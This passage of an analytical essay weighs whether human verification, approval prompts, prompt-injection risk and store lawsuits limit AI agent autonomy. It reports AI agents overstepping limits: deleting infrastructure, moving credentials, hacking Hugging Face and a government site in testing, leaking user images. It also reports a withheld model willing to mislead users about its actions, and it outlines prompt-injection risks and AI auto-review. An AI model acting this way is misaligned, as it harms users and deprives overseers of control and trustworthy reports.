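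People could also check only the claims that their decision depends on. The office manager might have six, such as the monthly price and the cancellation fee, and checking them would take less than five minutes at the pace Irons and colleagues measured. This already works with today's reports, and it saves most of the time that skipping the check entirely would save. Like checking every citation, it won't reveal a better provider that the report never mentioned.

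Many people seem to skip checking AI reports that aren't yet good enough to go unchecked. In a user study in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), ChatGPT's users checked sources more than users of any other system, yet they hovered over only about 22% of references and clicked about 12%. People were generally satisfied, even with systems whose references were less accurate. The study covered chatbot answers, and someone who has waited half an hour for a report may read it more carefully. But in the Work AI Institute's survey, 41% of workers said they sometimes handed in AI-generated work that they couldn't explain if asked.

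These people barely check the AI's work, so checking isn't what slows their research down. The step an agent removes is therefore a larger share of the work they still do, which supports Gwern's case. It also means having a human in the loop may not provide much protection, even when the AI only writes reports.

In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) expect the pressure to skip checks to grow. In their economic model, the cost of having an AI do a task keeps falling, while the cost of verifying the result depends on human time and experience. Companies then gain by using unchecked work, partly because other people bear some of the harm when it is wrong. The argument is theoretical and treats human checking as much harder to speed up than the results with retrieved paragraphs suggest. But it describes the office manager's choice fairly well, since an hour of checking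 becomes the longest remaining step once the reading takes 20 minutes.

Catalini and colleagues also warn that people may lose the ability to check AI's work. Junior staff become experts partly by doing routine work, so a company that gives this work to AI will train fewer experts. Using another AI to check the work is also risky, because two models may share blind spots and both get a claim wrong. Codreanu likewise expects scientists to need human validation for at least the short and medium term, however good the models get, because science relies on experiments, replication and expert judgment.

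## Whether errors, security and human approval hold autonomy back

An agent's mistaken order or email takes effect immediately, while an error in a report does no harm until somebody relies on it. Gwern accepts that people will reject agents that are considerably worse than the alternatives, so mistakes and attacks could in principle limit most AI to giving advice for years.

The companies that sell agents take a middle position, in which the system acts but people handle the important steps. OpenAI says Presence, its product for running agents inside businesses, can take approved actions and "escalate to people when needed". But someone has to decide which steps are important, and a company can change that decision without launching a new product.

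### Which steps OpenAI keeps for people

OpenAI's rules date back to Operator. The *Operator System Card* warns of hidden instructions on websites, mistakes that are hard to reverse and users who ask for harmful tasks. OpenAI therefore had Operator refuse high-risk tasks and ask before taking critical actions, and monitored the system for threats.

ChatGPT agent asked before making purchases, refused bank transfers and required users to supervise it when it sent emails, a feature OpenAI called Watch Mode. At its release, OpenAI's Sam Altman still advised people not to use it for anything high-stakes and to give it only the access a task required, according to PC Gamer's *OpenAI just launched its new ChatGPT Agent* (2025). He said OpenAI would "warn users heavily and give users freedom to take actions carefully".

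Users can write Custom Rules about what a dot may do alone and when it must ask. Mint reports that a dot needs the user's explicit consent to change a password or permanently delete data. For a purchase through ChatGPT Wallet, the user reviews the items, the total and the chosen card, then confirms with a face or fingerprint scan, according to Help Net Security's *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number* (2026). A dot can also pay with a card the user has saved on a store's website, again with approval.

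| Action | ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | Dots, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Logging in to a website | The user takes over the browser and types the password | The user approves a saved login, and the dot stays signed in |
| Buying something | The agent asks first | The user approves each purchase, with a face or fingerprint scan in ChatGPT Wallet |
| Sending an email | The user has to watch | The user's Custom Rules can require approval |
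| Changing a password or deleting data for good | The agent asks before consequential actions | The user has to give explicit consent |

Logging in now takes much less effort. A user approves a saved login once, and the ChatGPT dot stays signed in until the session expires or the user clears the browser's cookies, according to Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026). Payment approval has become slightly stricter, because it is harder to scan a fingerprint by accident than to type "yes" in a chat.

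Custom Rules rely on users to spell out some of the limits on what a dot may do. Tom's Guide's *7 rules you should give your ChatGPT Dot* recommends telling a dot that a budget isn't permission to spend, because someone who sets a $100 limit for a coffee maker may only want suggestions. It also recommends a rule that approval of one email doesn't cover later ones. Few people would need to explain either point to a human assistant, and many probably won't think to write it down until something has gone wrong.

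The available permissions can also be too broad. In October 2026, dots didn't accept read-only access to cloud storage, according to Chaco Prensa's *OpenAI busca ampliar su nuevo asistente dots* (2026), which draws on reporting by TechCrunch. Anyone who wanted a dot only to read their files and advise them therefore had to give it broader access. Alexander Embiricos, who leads OpenAI's product team for businesses, admitted that the company needed much finer controls. Until it builds them, some people will give AI the ability to act only because OpenAI offers no narrower option.

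### What one approval is worth

The rule for deciding whether to check a report also works for approval steps, with money in place of minutes. Asking pays if

*p* × *c* × *L* > *k*,

where *p*, *c* and *L* are again the chance of an error, the share of errors caught and the loss, and *k* is the cost of asking.

Suppose an agent is wrong 1% of the time, and its user catches half of the errors when asked to approve an action. Each question takes two minutes, which costs $1 for someone who earns $30 an hour. If a wrong grocery order would waste $20, asking saves an average of 10 cents, which is less than it costs. Asking is worthwhile for a vacation booking, where an error would waste $5,000 and the average saving is $25. The break-even point is a loss of $200, but it depends heavily on these assumptions.

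| Situation | Error rate | Errors caught | Cost of asking | Asking pays above a loss of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example | 1% | 50% | $1 | $200 |
| A more accurate agent | 0.1% | 50% | $1 | $2,000 |
| A user who has stopped paying attention | 1% | 10% | $1 | $1,000 |
| A six-second face scan | 1% | 50% | $0.05 | $10 |

If an agent makes a tenth as many mistakes, having a person approve its work becomes a waste of time for most household purchases. Gwern expects human involvement to end this way, without anyone being reckless. However, people will also give more valuable jobs to an agent they trust, and the larger possible losses make approval worthwhile again.

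Frequent questions about small steps can make users less careful when an agent asks about large ones. If an agent asks so often that its user agrees out of habit and catches only 10% of errors, asking about the $5,000 booking saves $5 on average instead of $25. A company that wants users to check important steps carefully therefore has a safety reason, as well as a commercial one, to stop its agent from asking about trivial ones.

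The loss from a mistaken action also depends more on how hard the action is to undo than on the price. Buying a $500 coat that can be returned for $10 in postage risks only about $10. Deleting the only copy of someone's wedding photos costs nothing but can't be undone, which explains why OpenAI singles out permanent deletion.

By this reasoning, it seems excessive for OpenAI to make users confirm every payment, even for a carton of milk. But a face scan is quick enough to justify asking about fairly small purchases, provided that people still look at the order, and reading a list of 30 groceries takes longer than six seconds. The approval also creates a record that can help in a dispute, according to Engadget's *You can now tempt fate and give your banking information to ChatGPT* (2026).

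One drawback of asking a person for approval is the wait. An agent that stops at midnight to ask about a cheap flight may not get an answer until eight in the morning, when the fare has gone. Gwern's argument is mainly about this delay, which matters a great deal when buying a sale fare but hardly at all when buying milk.

### Why an attack costs more once a system can act

A successful prompt injection against a tool that only writes reports can plant a false claim or, if the product's restrictions fail, leak private information. The same attack on an agent might make it forward the user's files or do something harmful on a website where the user is logged in. When OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, it acknowledged that successful attacks "can have greater impact" on a system that takes direct actions. Attacking an agent takes about the same work but offers a larger reward, so more people have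 a reason to try.

The approval formula treats the chance of an error and the size of the loss as separate numbers. Unlike ordinary mistakes, attacks link the two, because an attacker aims for the most expensive action available and tries to make it look routine. Months of harmless errands are therefore weak evidence that an agent is safe to connect to a business's accounts.

Models have become much better at ignoring planted instructions. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks written by OpenAI's automated attacker. Attacks succeeded more often when they came through tools and outside content, which make up most of what an agent reads. According to the security company NeuralTrust, the model scored a perfect 1.000 against injections through connectors, but 0.910 when it called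 functions in other software.

If 0.910 means that 9% of attacks worked, about one attack a month would succeed against an agent that faced ten a month. At the 0.05% rate, one would succeed about every 17 years. Testers make their attacks hard on purpose, so the everyday rate is probably lower than 9%, and dots launched on a newer model. But Xcelcor reports that OpenAI says its protections for dots reduce the risk without removing it.

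Asking users to confirm payments limits the damage, because most people would notice a purchase they never asked for. Approval helps less when it covers a period of time. A user might approve a login on Monday, and the dot might read a malicious page on Thursday while it is still signed in.

Limits are more dependable when they don't rely on a person or the model noticing an attack. OpenAI says the model never sees the password when a dot signs in through the password manager 1Password, so an attack can't make the model reveal it. ChatGPT Wallet gives the store a substitute card number, and the read-only limit on a dot's background research also works whether or not the model recognizes an attack. Prompt injection has changed how OpenAI builds agents, but it hasn't stopped the company from letting them use passwords and spend money.

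### Agents that exceeded their permission

Agents can also take unauthorized actions even when no attacker is involved. OpenAI tested how dots behave when their permissions change during a series of tasks, as when a manager lets a dot edit a budget in the morning and withdraws that permission after lunch. It found some moderately severe violations, but no severe breaches and no leaks of data to outsiders, according to Mint. In other tests, people tried to hijack dots or extract sensitive information. These tests showed that OpenAI needed to improve how dots handle sensitive disclosures and ask for confirmation.

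The results are fairly reassuring, but they come from the company that sells the product. The weakness in asking for confirmation may be more serious than its rating, because OpenAI relies on confirmation to limit the harm from the other failures.

GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, took unauthorized actions more often than GPT-5.5 did, according to NeuralTrust's reading of OpenAI's tests. These actions included deleting infrastructure and moving login credentials. OpenAI attributed the increase to the model's greater persistence. Customers want persistence in an agent that works for hours, so training for it can make agents both more useful and more likely to act without authorization.

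OpenAI's agents also caused several incidents in 2026. Over the summer, some of them gained internet access and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Altman called it the "most severe event we've seen", according to CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*. Agents also hacked an Australian government health website, and OpenAI apologized, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI unveils ‘Dots’ AI agents just a day after delaying model*. In another incident, agents leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users. In a milder one, they accessed public information on the websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau.

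The problem extends beyond OpenAI. The UK's AI Security Institute told agents to attack simulated computer networks and gave them live internet access so they could download tools. OpenAI says two of the 19 events the evaluation identified involved its GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest involved another lab's models. The instructions named the networks the agents could attack and several systems they had to leave alone. The institute meant everything outside the simulation to be off limits, but a prompt can't list every system on the internet. Someone who writes Custom Rules for a dot has the same difficulty on a smaller scale.

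Business Standard reports that the hacks of Hugging Face and the Australian website happened during OpenAI's internal testing. No customer was there to approve or refuse the models' actions, so a fingerprint scan at checkout wouldn't have prevented the hacks. They are evidence of how reliably the models stay within limits, but only indirect evidence about the products people buy.

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. A safety executive said it "didn't quite meet the bar of staying within scope and authorization". According to Business Standard, the model was also highly willing to mislead users about its actions. Such deception undermines human approval because a person who approves an action usually relies on the agent's own description of it. If that description is false, even a careful reader can miss nearly all of the agent's errors.

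Altman played down the decision, telling CNBC that the model was "a little bit worse on a few of the evals we look at". Even so, OpenAI gave up a release in a very competitive market because the model didn't stay within limits well enough. This is the best evidence that errors can slow the move to autonomy, though perhaps not for long. OpenAI launched dots the next day using the older GPT-6 Astra, and released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

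### Whether people keep approving

Many users seem to find approval annoying. Embiricos said that OpenAI had received criticism because dots launched with cautious settings that made them constantly ask for permission, and that it would adjust those settings. On December 2, OpenAI announced that a dot had become "less likely to ask for permission you've already given" but still checked before important actions, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Wants to Connect Dots AI Agent to New Users* (2026). A dot can stop asking twice about the same email without any loss to users, but they would lose real control if it took approval of one email as approval of similar ones.

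The best data on approval habits come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In a February 2026 study, Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of them. Among people with 750 sessions, the share was over 40%, according to a summary on jc-aiwiki. Claude Code asks about every action unless the user changes the settings, so part of the increase may come from people setting the product up as they prefer. Anthropic acknowledges this in the text The Greek Courier reposted as *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). People who reach 750 sessions are also unusually keen and may have been more willing to trust the agent from the start.

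As users gained experience, the rate at which they interrupted Claude rose from 5% to about 9%. They still supervised it, but instead of approving each step, they stepped in when something looked wrong, much as Sotala and Yampolskiy expected soldiers to move from "in the loop" to "on the loop". This suits programmers, who are often at the screen and can usually restore an earlier version of their code. It would suit a dot less well, because the dot might send an email while its user is asleep and can't interrupt it.

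Anthropic also found that people gave Claude less freedom than it could handle, which it calls a "deployment overhang". The longest uninterrupted stretches of work grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 in about three months, and they grew steadily rather than jumping with each new model. The Decoder lists growing trust, more ambitious tasks and steady product improvements as possible reasons. If Anthropic is right, people's caution was holding autonomy back in early 2026 but was already easing.

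Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* cites a figure that users approve 93% of what the agent asks to do. The approval rate alone can't tell us whether users read the requests or rubber-stamp them. If 99% of the proposed actions were fine, a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of them. We would also need to know how many of the bad requests users refused.

Companies have also begun to use AI to do the reviewing. In ChatGPT Work's auto-review feature, one of OpenAI's most advanced models checks important actions involving connected tools before they happen, to help prevent unauthorized sharing of sensitive information. Dots have "a separate check" before they act, according to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026).

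An invented example shows how review by a model can reduce the need for human approval. If the review costs one cent and catches half of the errors, it is worthwhile whenever an error would cost more than $2. It cuts the error rate from 1% of actions to 0.5%, so the loss at which it pays to ask a person as well rises from $200 to $400. If people tend to miss the same errors as the model and catch only a quarter of those that remain, that threshold rises to $800. A person is then still worth asking about the $5,000 booking, but no longer about decisions where an error would cost between $200 and $800.

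OpenAI presents auto-review as an additional layer of protection, and it may well catch things that a tired person would miss. It also closely fits Gwern's argument, since a fast machine takes over part of a slow human step. Companies have sold agents despite the need for human approval, and that need has given them a reason to automate the approval.

According to Blockchain News, Anthropic's researchers argue against rules requiring a person to approve every action, because they would add delay without making anyone safer. Anthropic stands to gain from this conclusion, but the arithmetic supports it for low-stakes, reversible actions, though not for those that could lose someone's savings.

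OpenAI also loosened its written principles for its models a little in November 2026. It let users override the instruction to control and communicate side effects, which thezvi notes with regret in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*. The change may make no practical difference, because users could apparently already authorize much the same things.

Gwern's prediction that approval steps would loosen has largely come true within two years for logins and everyday actions, but not for payments. According to The Insider's *OpenAI запустила ChatGPT Wallet*, OpenAI expects people eventually to set spending limits, product categories and times in advance, then let agents buy within them without approval for each purchase. Whether banks, card networks and customers will accept this probably depends on how many disputes the current system produces.

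### Stores, courts and launch dates

An agent's autonomy also depends on whether other companies let it use their services. In November 2025, Amazon sued Perplexity over Comet, a browser whose assistant can log in to a customer's Amazon account and place orders. A federal judge barred the assistant from Amazon in March 2026, finding "strong evidence" that it broke a computer-hacking law.

In August, an appeals court overturned the ban. It reasoned that Perplexity's users were the ones accessing Amazon, using Comet as a tool, according to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*. The court also said a ban "would impair consumer choice", MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026) reported. In September, the court left its ruling in place.

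Amazon then switched to contract law in an amended complaint, according to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026). On December 1, a judge dismissed part of that complaint but let Amazon's claims about Perplexity's assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed, according to *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (Eslinger, 2026). The dispute is still open, although Perplexity has won the most important ruling so far.

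A store can block an agent without winning in court. Amazon was already blocking Meta's Muse on the day it filed the new complaint, with a message that unauthorized agents violate the terms its customers have accepted. Amazon argues that a shopping agent should identify itself and let each store decide whether to take part, as delivery apps do with restaurants. It also alleges that Muse stores customers' credentials, while Meta says Muse can't see people's passwords.

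Amazon has commercial reasons too. It complains that agents bypass the personalized parts of its pages, and Perplexity says Amazon's real objection is that AI agents "don’t have eyeballs" for its advertising. Engadget reports that Delta and United also refuse purchases by agents. Other sellers may block agents by accident, because fraud systems can mistake their legitimate orders for fraudulent ones. OpenAI has published instructions that help websites recognize agents, and it is working with payment and fraud-prevention companies on the same problem.

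These barriers mostly redirect the pressure to build agents. Someone whose agent can't shop at Amazon can send it to Walmart or place the Amazon order themselves. Companies that sell agents have a reason to negotiate with stores and card networks, which is easier for Meta or OpenAI than for a startup. If a store refuses every outside agent, other companies' AI will be limited to advising the store's customers, however reliable the AI becomes.

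Regional launches have also caused delays. ChatGPT agent came out in July 2025 without the European Economic Area or Switzerland, where OpenAI said only that it was still working on access. On December 2, 2026, about two months after the first release, OpenAI brought dots to European subscribers who had lacked them. ChatGPT Wallet is still limited to the US. We can't tell how much of this is due to regulation. But a two-month delay slows the spread of agents without changing its direction, and the same is true when a company withholds a model until it can trust it.

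Some resistance comes from people who don't want to deal with a machine. Embiricos doesn't plan to ever meet with someone else's agent, and employs a human assistant because OpenAI's corporate partners prefer to deal with a person.
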